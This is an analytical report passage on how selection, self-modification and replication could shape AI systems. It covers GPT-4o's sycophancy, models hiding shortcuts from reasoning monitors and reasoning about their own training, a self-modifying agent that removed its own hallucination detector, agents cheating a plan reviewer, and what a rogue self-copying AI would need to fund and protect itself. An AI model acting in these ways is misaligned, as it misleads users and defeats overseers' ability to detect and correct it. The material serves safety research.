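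Users' preferences also influenced the decision to release the new version. OpenAI first tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the company's release checks tested for flattery. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

OpenAI began restoring the old version three days after completing the release. Boudry could fairly call this domestication, since people noticed a bad trait and removed it within a week. But the company had chosen that trait, or at least the scores that produced it, and had overruled the people who sensed a problem. OpenAI corrected it quickly because millions of users could see the flattery. A model that had learned to mislead them convincingly might have earned the same approval with far fewer complaints.

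OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. Outside pressure also works against flattery. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded records from OpenAI about sycophancy, child safety and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

### The users who fought to keep a model

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the same day. Users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. This was the calmer version from before the April update, but it still had a reputation for what The Decoder called "people-pleasing" in *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

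OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, about six months after restoring it, and this time did not bring it back. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Campaigners replied that this figure understated demand because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all.

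The campaign continued under the name Keep4o. By 11 October 2026 its main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Supporters first wanted GPT-4o back, then wanted OpenAI to publish its weights, and some now ask only for a promise not to delete them. OpenAI was due to remove the oldest version from its service for developers on 23 October, and will shut down the remaining general-purpose text versions there on 14 January 2027.

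GPT-4o survived longer partly because people were attached to it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protests, found that some users had built their work around the model, while others saw it as a companion and grieved for it. Both kinds of complaint became a protest about fairness when users lost the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts by subject. The largest group, 30 per cent, combined people's experiences with GPT-4o and their views on OpenAI's conduct. Good notice and a better replacement might have satisfied many of these people.

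A model that people love is harder to withdraw, which gives it an advantage unrelated to how well it works. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions one researcher's warning that a model trained for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o tried to bring this about, but a model can gain this advantage without intending to, just as a flower attracts bees without planning to. GPT-4o's advantage was small because OpenAI held the only copy of the weights and could outlast users' protests.

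A popular trait can persist in a lineage of models after the original model is gone, either through the company's designers or through users. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gained more personality and let users adjust the warmth of the replies. Shortly before GPT-4o was shut down in February, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were trying to preserve its character without its weights.

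Warmth is often welcome, and a company can offer it without flattery, so the case doesn't show that selection favored a harmful trait. But families have sued OpenAI since August 2025, and seven lawsuits filed that November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations, according to 量子位. The qualities that led some people to defend the model may be related to the ones that others believe did harm.

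### Personas that ask to be passed on

Some chatbot personas seem to spread with their users' help. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a September 2025 LessWrong essay based on posts she found online, mostly on Reddit. In her account, a user has long, often mystical conversations with a chatbot, most commonly GPT-4o, until it takes on a lasting persona that claims to have awakened. The user then posts its manifestos, campaigns for AI rights and shares prompts, which Lopez calls "seeds", meant to produce a similar persona in other people's chatbots.

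If she is right, this comes closer to evolution than anything else in this section. A seed is a text that can pass between chatbots, people can alter it, and some seeds presumably get more people to share them than others. The persona would not need its own computer or a copy of the model's weights, because its host would copy the seed.

The evidence for this is weak. Lopez collected striking posts rather than randomly sampling chatbot users, so we can't tell how common the pattern is. It is often unclear whether the chatbot or the user had the idea of posting a seed. Personas may also resemble one another because the same model responds similarly to similar people, not because one persona descended from another.

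Researchers could test part of this by pasting seeds into some new chats and equally mystical texts by people into others, then comparing how often the described persona appears. They could also track edited versions of each seed to see whether some wordings are reposted more often. Without such data, the personas are a plausible example of inheritance through prompts, but they don't yet show selection.

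### When a penalty hides the behaviour

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for signs of problems. One common problem is that a model earns the reward through a shortcut without doing the task, such as by writing a program that recognizes the test questions and prints the expected answers.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which this kind of monitoring went wrong. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved much more than it had.

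The penalty punished talking about a shortcut, so training favoured not mentioning it. This happened by accident in a single run, and it doesn't show how often other penalties have the same effect. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that tempted it to, though in rare cases the model tried to game its grading during training.

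In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry compare imperfect attempts to control evolving AI with antibiotics, which favour the bacteria that resist them. The comparison fits Google's case quite well, except that bacteria are separate organisms that live or die, while training acted on the possible answers of one model.

### What tests of behaviour can miss

The run at Google also supports the warning by Müller and colleagues that tests of outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks. A company that runs 10,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failure. It would need about 300,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If customers gave the model ten million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

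The same limit prevents the company from selecting the safer of two models. If one fails once in 100,000 tasks and the other once in a million, both will usually pass 10,000 tests without an error, and the company will choose between them on speed or price. A rare failure can therefore persist through many generations of careful selection, or become more common if it accompanies a trait customers want.

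These figures are valid only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it doesn't, more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. The Avida organisms, for example, stopped copying themselves only when they received the test inputs.

Developers have advantages that dog breeders lacked. They can run identical copies of a model through thousands of situations, search for inputs that make it fail, and read its reasoning. Müller and colleagues' comparison with breeding by appearance is therefore somewhat too pessimistic. But written reasoning is also a kind of behaviour, and Google's model learned to leave things out of it.

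### A model that considers its own training

Also in October 2026, the safety company Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. Apollo found that GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned unprompted about how its actions during training would affect later versions. This reasoning seemed aimed at protecting what it took to be its developers' intended goals. Apollo warned that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals.

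The Price equation shows that selection can't change a trait that is unrelated to success. Suppose two models both give the answers that training rewards, but one has a harmful goal. The goal makes no difference to the reward, so training can't select against it. A model that understood this could keep the goal by behaving well until training ended.

Apollo's finding falls far short of that. The reasoning was occasional and appeared to serve the developers' aims. Writing about protecting a goal also doesn't show that the model protected one. To find out, researchers would have to test whether the goal survived better in training episodes with this reasoning than in those without it. The finding does make it harder to assume that models don't take their training into account while it is happening.

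### The case that people are breeding AI to please

The systems theorist Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues by contrast that people make AI systems submissive, even sycophantic, by selecting them for usefulness, and that nothing in the systems' training would produce a desire for power. Like Boudry and Friederich, he traces the wish to dominate to natural selection.

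Heylighen does see a danger in this, because a chatbot that always agrees can reinforce a user's delusions. His argument fits GPT-4o's flattery better than a story about power-hungry machines does. But a system can also please people by misleading them, as in Harris's model and as the bidding agents did with their client.

Companies also retrain models that deceive. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that companies are racing towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on alignment tests. Customers want software they can trust, which does put pressure on companies to reduce deception, but that pressure acts only on deception that somebody detects. Better scores could mean that models deceive less in general, or only that they deceive less in the situations the tests cover.

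### Is the deception only a story?

Müller and colleagues wrote in their April paper that AI already shows "deceptive competence", along with hidden triggers (cues that make an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave) that survive ordinary safety training. Boudry answers that most of what looks like deception is a language model continuing a story. The model learned from text written by people, who often lie, so it produces lies where they fit the story. He credits the AI researcher Séb Krier with observing that a model in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would, just as it will declare its love in a romance.

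This is a good reason to distrust dramatic tests in which a model discovers that its makers plan to replace it and then blackmails one of them. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers a related explanation, that models act out misbehaviour to please the researchers who are looking for it. Story continuation may also explain why the bidding agents lied so often at the start, since people exaggerate in bids too.

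Imitation of human text explains less well why deception increases during training. The agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* became more deceptive when researchers rewarded them for profit, although they were playing the same kind of bargaining game as before. If they were only continuing a familiar story, training for profit should have made little difference. The most likely explanation is that models learn many ways of behaving from human text, including lying, and the reward then makes some of them more common.

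Boudry's second argument is about interests. In a later essay, he explains that a moth with false eyes on its wings doesn't intend to deceive anyone, but the genes for that pattern spread because the deception works. He writes that a deployed language model has no such stake, since its propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is true of a single conversation that nobody uses for training, but it was not true of GPT-4o in April 2025, when users' ratings helped determine both how the model answered and whether OpenAI released it. An answer that misleads a user into pressing thumbs-up is more likely to shape the next version than one that doesn't.

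In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. A customer cheated by a lying agent also loses the same money either way, but the origin matters a great deal for predicting future deception. Lies that come from stories should become rarer when developers change the stories, while lies that are rewarded should return wherever the reward remains.

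### Observations that would separate the explanations

Better experiments could tell these explanations apart, and several of them would be cheap.

| What to measure | If rewards favour deception | If models are continuing stories | If companies are breeding deception out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies on the same prompts, after training on winning answers or on randomly chosen ones | More lies after training on winners | About the same in both | More lies after training on winners, until the company corrects it |
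| Lies in a dull task with no hint of a rogue AI | Common wherever lying pays | Rare | Rarer with each release |
| Lies in new tests that developers never used for training | Little or no improvement, even if old tests improve | Depends on the plot of each test | Improvement in old and new tests alike |
| Sales of equally capable models that differ in honesty | Less honest models gain customers | No prediction | More honest models gain customers |

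The explanations can all be partly right, and the answer may differ between uses. The market should select against a coding assistant that falsely reports success, because its owner will be annoyed by the end of the day. It may not select against a sales agent that misleads other people's customers, because the agent's owner may be happy with it for years.

Researchers have made the most progress on the first row, where *Used Car Salesbots?* and, less clearly, *Moloch's Bargain* suggest that rewards can increase deception. The last row matters most for evolution because it concerns which models companies go on to copy. AI companies can best fill it in because they already compare rival versions of a model on real users before a release. They could audit both versions for honesty and publish how often the less honest one won.

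## AI systems that change themselves, and whether people can keep pace

When a company tests a model before release, it learns how the model behaves at that time. The test results are less useful if the system later rewrites its own code or its behavior changes as it learns from its work. If AI systems help design their successors, new versions may arrive faster than people can test them.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

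The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove the change would help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a realistic AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. Its system evolves coding agents by repeating four steps.

1. It keeps an archive of agents. The archive starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files.

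2. It picks a parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

3. The parent rewrites itself. It studies the records of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and adds that feature to a copy of its code.

4. The new agent takes a test. It tries ten programming tasks, then 50 more if it passes, and the most promising agents go on to a total of 200. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, however low its score.

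After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Some commercial agents already did better on SWE-bench in 2025, but the self-modifying agents improved only the program around the model and left its weights unchanged. For example, they learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

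These improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19 per cent of the tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. A safety test of a model on its own could therefore badly underestimate what the model can do inside a program that a person or an agent writes later.

The run was Darwinian evolution in the full sense, because the agents differed, inherited code and left unequal numbers of successors. The line that led to the best agent included two that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only its latest agent instead of an archive made less progress.

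The Darwin Gödel Machine changed itself far less often than the hundreds or thousands of times an hour that Hendrycks expects. Its run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and produced a new agent roughly every four hours, so one person could have read every change.

### An agent that switched off its own detector

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to eliminate a fault. When its input was very long, the model sometimes claimed to have run a program when it hadn't, and made up the result. To catch this, the researchers had the software add special markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool. Markers in the model's own text meant that it was imitating tool use.

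One agent got the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its line. It had removed the code that produced the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, so the detector found nothing even though the model could still invent results. Another agent scored 1.67 legitimately, and its line had tried methods such as deleting invented results from the text.

Anyone selecting agents by score alone would have preferred the one that cheated. Yet the agent may not have been trying to cheat, since a note in its new code describes the change as a switch to a more structured format, which is routine tidying. The change raised its score either way. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring code from the agents, which they found made this kind of cheating less common but did not prevent it.

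### AlphaEvolve and later systems

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves programs to solve a particular problem. It keeps a population of programs, a language model "mutates" some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). In the version described in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores return to the population.

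Most of these programs are not AI systems, and the model that writes the mutations doesn't evolve with them. But *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Training a large model consists mostly of multiplying matrices, so a faster method can shorten the next model's training.

Guiding AlphaEvolve takes a lot of human work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

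Several newer systems give agents more control over how they change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The latter scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, which favours agents that produce better agents, even if they are not the best at the task themselves. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a 2026 system called Hyperagents lets agents edit even the procedure they use to modify themselves.

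### Who sets the test

Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as "edging closer" to open competition. Boudry disagrees because people chose the benchmarks that largely determined which agents had offspring.

Boudry is right about Zhang and colleagues' system. People directed its selection, since they wrote the rule for choosing parent agents, the agents couldn't change that rule, and the researchers could stop the run at any time. The agents ran in a sealed environment and did not have to compete for anything outside it.

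But the researchers chose a standard, and a program applied it to each agent. The agent that removed the markers shows that a trait can meet the standard without being what the breeder wanted. This can also happen in animal breeding, but a program that selects parents only by score won't detect it.

The newer systems give some support to Müller and colleagues' view of the trend. Hyperagents can already rewrite how they make changes, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions of their system might modify the rule for choosing parents. An agent that could change that rule or the test would be doing part of the breeder's job. Whether people still direct the selection in such a system therefore depends on who can edit the test and that rule, and on whether anyone would notice if an agent did.

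### Agents that become less safe at work

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean unintended harmful changes in agents that improve themselves. Its experiments mostly followed single agents, so they measured what this report calls adaptation.

In one experiment, a coding agent went through three rounds of ordinary bug-fixing and saved the strategies it learned. The researchers then asked it for harmful code. The agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4 per cent without saved strategies to 54.4 per cent with them, while the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. With saved strategies, the remaining quarter of requests produced neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

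Another experiment used a program that searches for better ways to organize an agent's work. The search produced a seemingly harmless method in which the agent writes three answers and picks one. When the request was harmful, the agent tended to pick the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies. They told the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and told the second agent to consider safety when choosing an answer.

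| | Before the change | After the change | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with saved strategies: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Coding agent with saved strategies: attacks that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent that picks from three answers: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent that picks from three answers: attacks that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

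Both remedies helped, but neither restored the original level of safety. Models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated also became less safe, even though the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss.

The loss of safety can also be sudden. The researchers simulated 100 rounds of conversation between a customer service agent and its users, testing the agent every ten rounds. It stayed safe through round 50 but failed badly at round 60. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, from which it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A company that tested the agent only before release, or even at round 50, would have missed the problem.

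Other results in the paper need more caution. In 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, leading models given memories of past successes often repeated what had earned good ratings, at the user's expense. One medical agent told a patient with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved unsafely in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never did so without the memories. But the researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the figure doesn't show how often models would behave unsafely in ordinary use.

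The agents also made and reused tools unsafely in 65.5 per cent of 25 test cases. The researchers designed each case around a known type of security flaw and didn't measure how often the same models write insecure code when they have no saved tools. The result shows that a flaw can persist from one job to the next, but it doesn't show that agents become less careful over time.

When the agents collected tools from the internet, they rarely noticed hidden malicious code. The best model rejected 7.3 per cent of the infected tools. When told directly to check for danger, it rejected 69 per cent.

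The refund habit would become an example of evolution if it spread between agents. Suppose a company regularly copied the memories of its highest-rated service agents into all the others. Agents that gave unjustified refunds would get high ratings, so more and more agents would inherit the habit.

### Continual Harness

A harness is the program that surrounds a model and holds its instructions, tools and memory. In *Continual Harness*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite their own harnesses while playing Pokémon games. At regular intervals, the same model, in a second role called the Refiner, read the recent play, looked for failures such as walking in circles, and edited the agent's instructions, helper agents, saved routines and notes. The game continued without a restart, and no person approved the edits.

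When Gemini 3.1 Pro could edit its own harness, its typical run of Pokémon Emerald reached all 31 milestones for $130 of computing. With a plain harness that it couldn't edit, the same model reached 98 per cent of them for $215. Weaker models gained less from self-editing, and the weakest did worse with it. Flash-Lite, a smaller version of Gemini, reached 20 per cent of the milestones with the plain harness but only 3 to 13 per cent when it could edit its own. This suggests that self-editing will become more useful as models improve.

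Pokémon is a relatively easy test because models are trained on a lot of text about it. In *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), an agent made quick progress in Pokémon Red but got stuck in the first town of Pokémon Brown, a much less familiar game. Continual Harness has since done fairly well on unfamiliar games. In a follow-up post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten reports that it scored 20.5 per cent on 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, which hide their rules from the player. Another self-improving harness using the same model scored 8.3 per cent and cost about seven times as much. The Continual Harness agent used routines it had saved for 62 per cent of its moves. Karten adds that misleading evidence can still lead the agent to false conclusions about a game.

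In earlier Pokémon runs, in which people also edited the harness, the model found a loophole in a button-pressing tool and, without being asked, turned it into a general way to press long sequences of buttons. This did no harm in a game, but an agent that found a similar way around a restriction on a company's computers could pass the workaround on in its saved tools.

Karten and colleagues also started some new games with the harness from an earlier run, without selecting among competing harnesses. In Pokémon Red, agents that inherited a harness and kept editing it reached every milestone more efficiently than agents that started from scratch.

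Developers can check an edit before it takes effect. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), a proposed harness stays separate from the one in service until an evaluator has confirmed that it helps and that the agent can still do what it did reliably before. *Prime Agent* (2026) records each edit with its reason and lets developers restore an earlier version. Both were designed mainly to keep the agent useful, but a developer could have the same evaluator repeat the pre-release safety tests. That would probably have caught the coding agent's loss of refusals, but it would catch a problem like the refund habit only if someone had thought to test for it.

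### Recursive self-improvement

The model inside a harness limits how much changes to the harness can improve the system. A larger acceleration would require recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps produce better models, which are then better at producing the next ones.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, written in the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine than people could, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

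Recursive improvement speeds up only if research speed grows faster than the difficulty of the problems. As an invented example, suppose that people take 12 months to produce a new generation of AI, and that each generation makes research 25 per cent faster. If every generation needs the same amount of work, the next ones take 9.6 months, then 7.7, then 6.1, and even an endless series would fit into five years. But if each generation also needs 50 per cent more work than the one before, the next ones take 14.4 months, then 17.3, and progress slows down.

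The Darwin Gödel Machine showed a limited form of recursion, in which improved agents made further changes to the system's agents. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes instead, the scores rose at first but soon levelled off. Agents that had become better at coding were apparently also better at improving agents. The system did not retrain the underlying model, because that would have required far more computing power.

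### AI agents as alignment researchers

The best recent measurements of automated AI research come from work on safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models, with about half an hour of training per attempt. A separate program scored the results.

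For all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people with AI safety experience who had proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human participants received $150.

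Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest because its conditions favoured the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So one AI did a good part of the work of aligning a slightly stronger one, at least for the ten failures the researchers measured.

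Chen and colleagues found cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent submitted the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from cheating, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught.

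This research gives reason to hope that correction can keep up with change, since it shows that AI can speed up repairs too. But the agents needed people to identify the failures and build the tests. Without a test for a new or rare failure, they would have had nothing to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research has no clear score, and that AI systems could produce convincing work on it with errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, which would lead developers to trust a model they should not.

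Chen and colleagues also expect alignment research to improve more slowly than capability research, because feedback on capability is easier to get. An agent can find out in seconds whether a program runs, but a failure that appears only after days of independent work takes days to observe even once.

### Computing power and experiments

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments take computing power and time. Suppose thinking and programming take half of a project's time and experiments take the other half. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times as fast but the experiments take as long as before, the project becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time at all, the project would be only twice as fast.

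This limit affects the systems above differently. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks and cost a lot of money, although it trained no models. The safety agents could try hundreds of ideas because testing each one took only half an hour on a single processor. A company can't try hundreds of ideas at the scale of its largest model, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

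AI can loosen the limit by predicting which experiments are worth running or by reducing the computing each experiment needs, as AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication could. A shortage of chips or electricity would be harder to get around, because people have to build factories and power stations. These limits make an intelligence explosion within days less likely than Good's argument alone implies. Progress could still be several times faster than today's, which could be too fast for yearly audits and new laws.

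Boudry thinks that escaped AI could become an existential threat only if it improved itself so fast that it won before anyone could respond. He considers this implausible, but the parasites and predators he cites as precedents never redesigned themselves, so they are weak evidence about a system that can. Limits on computing power support his conclusion better, especially for an escaped system, which would have to get chips without its owner's help.

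### Planned change and natural selection

Some people might find self-directed redesign less worrying than natural selection because it is planned. An AI that designs its successor can choose traits that serve its purpose. If its purpose is to help people, Boudry and Friederich's argument gives no reason to expect its successors to become selfish.

This is a good objection to the claim that all rapid change produces selfishness. But planning protects people only if the designer has the right aims and carries them out correctly. A designer with a slightly wrong standard would apply that standard to every successor, and instrumental convergence, if it is real, would give almost any designer a reason to make its successors hard to switch off.

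Planned redesign can also gradually remove people from the selection. They may stop proposing changes, then stop reading them, and finally stop writing the tests. Companies might take the first step because human guidance doesn't always improve results. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents told to start from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which gives a company that wants fast results little reason to pay for that guidance. People still wrote the tests in that study, and that is the part of the work they would most need to keep.

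Planning within each lineage also doesn't prevent selection between lineages. In Harris's model, AI systems design their own successors, but people still control selection, as breeders do, because they allocate the computing power. If the systems could obtain computing power themselves, careful planning could merely speed up the competition.

### How the speeds compare

The studies in this section give some idea of how fast these changes are and what it takes to correct them.

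| What changes | Speed in the studies | What correction needs |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's code in the Darwin Gödel Machine | One new agent about every four hours | Someone who reads the code as well as the scores |
| A customer service agent's memory | Safe at round 50, unsafe at round 60 | Frequent tests and an earlier memory to restore |
| A game-playing agent's harness | Repeated edits during a single run | An automatic check before each edit takes effect |
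| Training methods for small models | An average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea | People who identify new failures and build tests for them |

All of these changes are slow enough for a computer to check, and some are slow enough for a person. The hardest part is often noticing that something is wrong. Users could see the flattery in GPT-4o, but nobody can start repairing a fault that no user sees and no test measures, even if the repair would be quick.

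People also have to correct enough of the copies in every generation, so checks have to keep up as new generations appear. Rana and Singh want an independent log of an agent's riskiest actions, which would let automatic monitors work at the agent's speed.

### Anthropic's delay

People can also slow the changes down. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this was the sequel to a September essay that called for slower AI development.

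The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no safety incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

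As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This directly slows recursive self-improvement. The wait lengthens a six-month development cycle by only about 8 per cent. If AI shortened the cycle to one month, the same wait would lengthen it by almost 50 per cent, so its effect would grow when people most needed the time. Amodei wants the law to go further, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among his proposals.

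The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Much of the difference is probably because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay and its competitors have not stopped. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

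The group's estimate comes from a forecasting model, and it measures only how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Even if no one else slowed down, Anthropic could still use the six weeks to fix problems in its next model before training begins, and better security could keep thieves from copying the weights.

The 14-day wait, however, applies only to new frontier models, so it doesn't cover agents that improve by rewriting the program around a model the company already uses. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench this way in about 14 days.

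## Whether AI systems can copy themselves and survive without human help

A company can postpone training, restore an agent's earlier memory or withdraw a faulty model because it controls the computers its systems run on. It would lose that control over a system that could copy itself onto other people's machines and keep running there. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this rogue replication, meaning a self-sustaining population that continues after its original task ends and runs without anyone's permission.

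An unauthorised copy of an AI system could start a population that survives without human help only if it and its later copies covered their costs, kept copying themselves and withstood people's attempts to remove them.

### What an escaped system would need

| Need | What it involves | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Having the file that holds the model | The company that keeps the file secret; nobody, once the file is public |
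| Computing power and money | Finding machines that can run the model and covering their cost | Cloud companies, banks and the machines' owners |
| A working copy | Getting the copy to run, act and make further copies | Security staff and automatic monitoring |
| Survival after discovery | Keeping some copies running while people remove others | Many companies and governments acting together |

Weights are the easiest thing for a self-replicating AI system to obtain because companies publish capable models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. Guarding the weights of a leading model therefore delays self-replication by less than a year, unless companies stop publishing models capable of it. An agent can also use a model through a company's online service without having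 the weights, but the company can then stop it by closing the account.

An AI system surviving without human help would need a continuing supply of money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent as self-funded once its expected income covers the cost of running the model, storing its data and using paid services. Suppose one copy needs eight rented chips at $2 an hour each. It would have to earn $16 an hour, or about $140,000 a year, to keep running, and more to pay for another copy.

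Whether self-copying AI systems survive after they are discovered depends partly on how well people cooperate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that once a population of AI systems has spread across many organisations' computers, no one has the authority to order a shutdown everywhere.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built the RepliBench benchmark to measure these abilities separately. It contains 20 evaluations, and the institute has tracked results on 11 of them over time. These cover obtaining weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy and keeping it running. The models attempt simplified versions of real actions, such as buying computing time from a cloud company, in a controlled environment.

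The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent. The five best models were strongest at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

A system has to complete every step to replicate, so a 60 per cent average can mean a much lower chance of replicating. If it had an independent 60 per cent chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. But an escaped system might be able to try again. Twenty independent attempts would give it a 94 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, unless an early failure alerted someone. The danger therefore depends heavily on how quickly people notice failed attempts.

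*Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) stated that agents still could not replicate fully on their own using publicly available techniques. But it based this on the institute's 2025 work, whose scores probably understate what the best models can do now. The institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. If that continued, the length would have roughly quadrupled between summer 2025 and the end of 2026.

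On 1 December 2026, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two models had solved the institute's hardest hacking range, a practice network for testing attacks, although nobody had planted a flaw for them to find. This is strong evidence that models have become better at breaking into computers. It is weaker evidence about whether they can stay on those computers once people start looking for them, which was one of their main weaknesses on RepliBench.

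### The Fudan University tests

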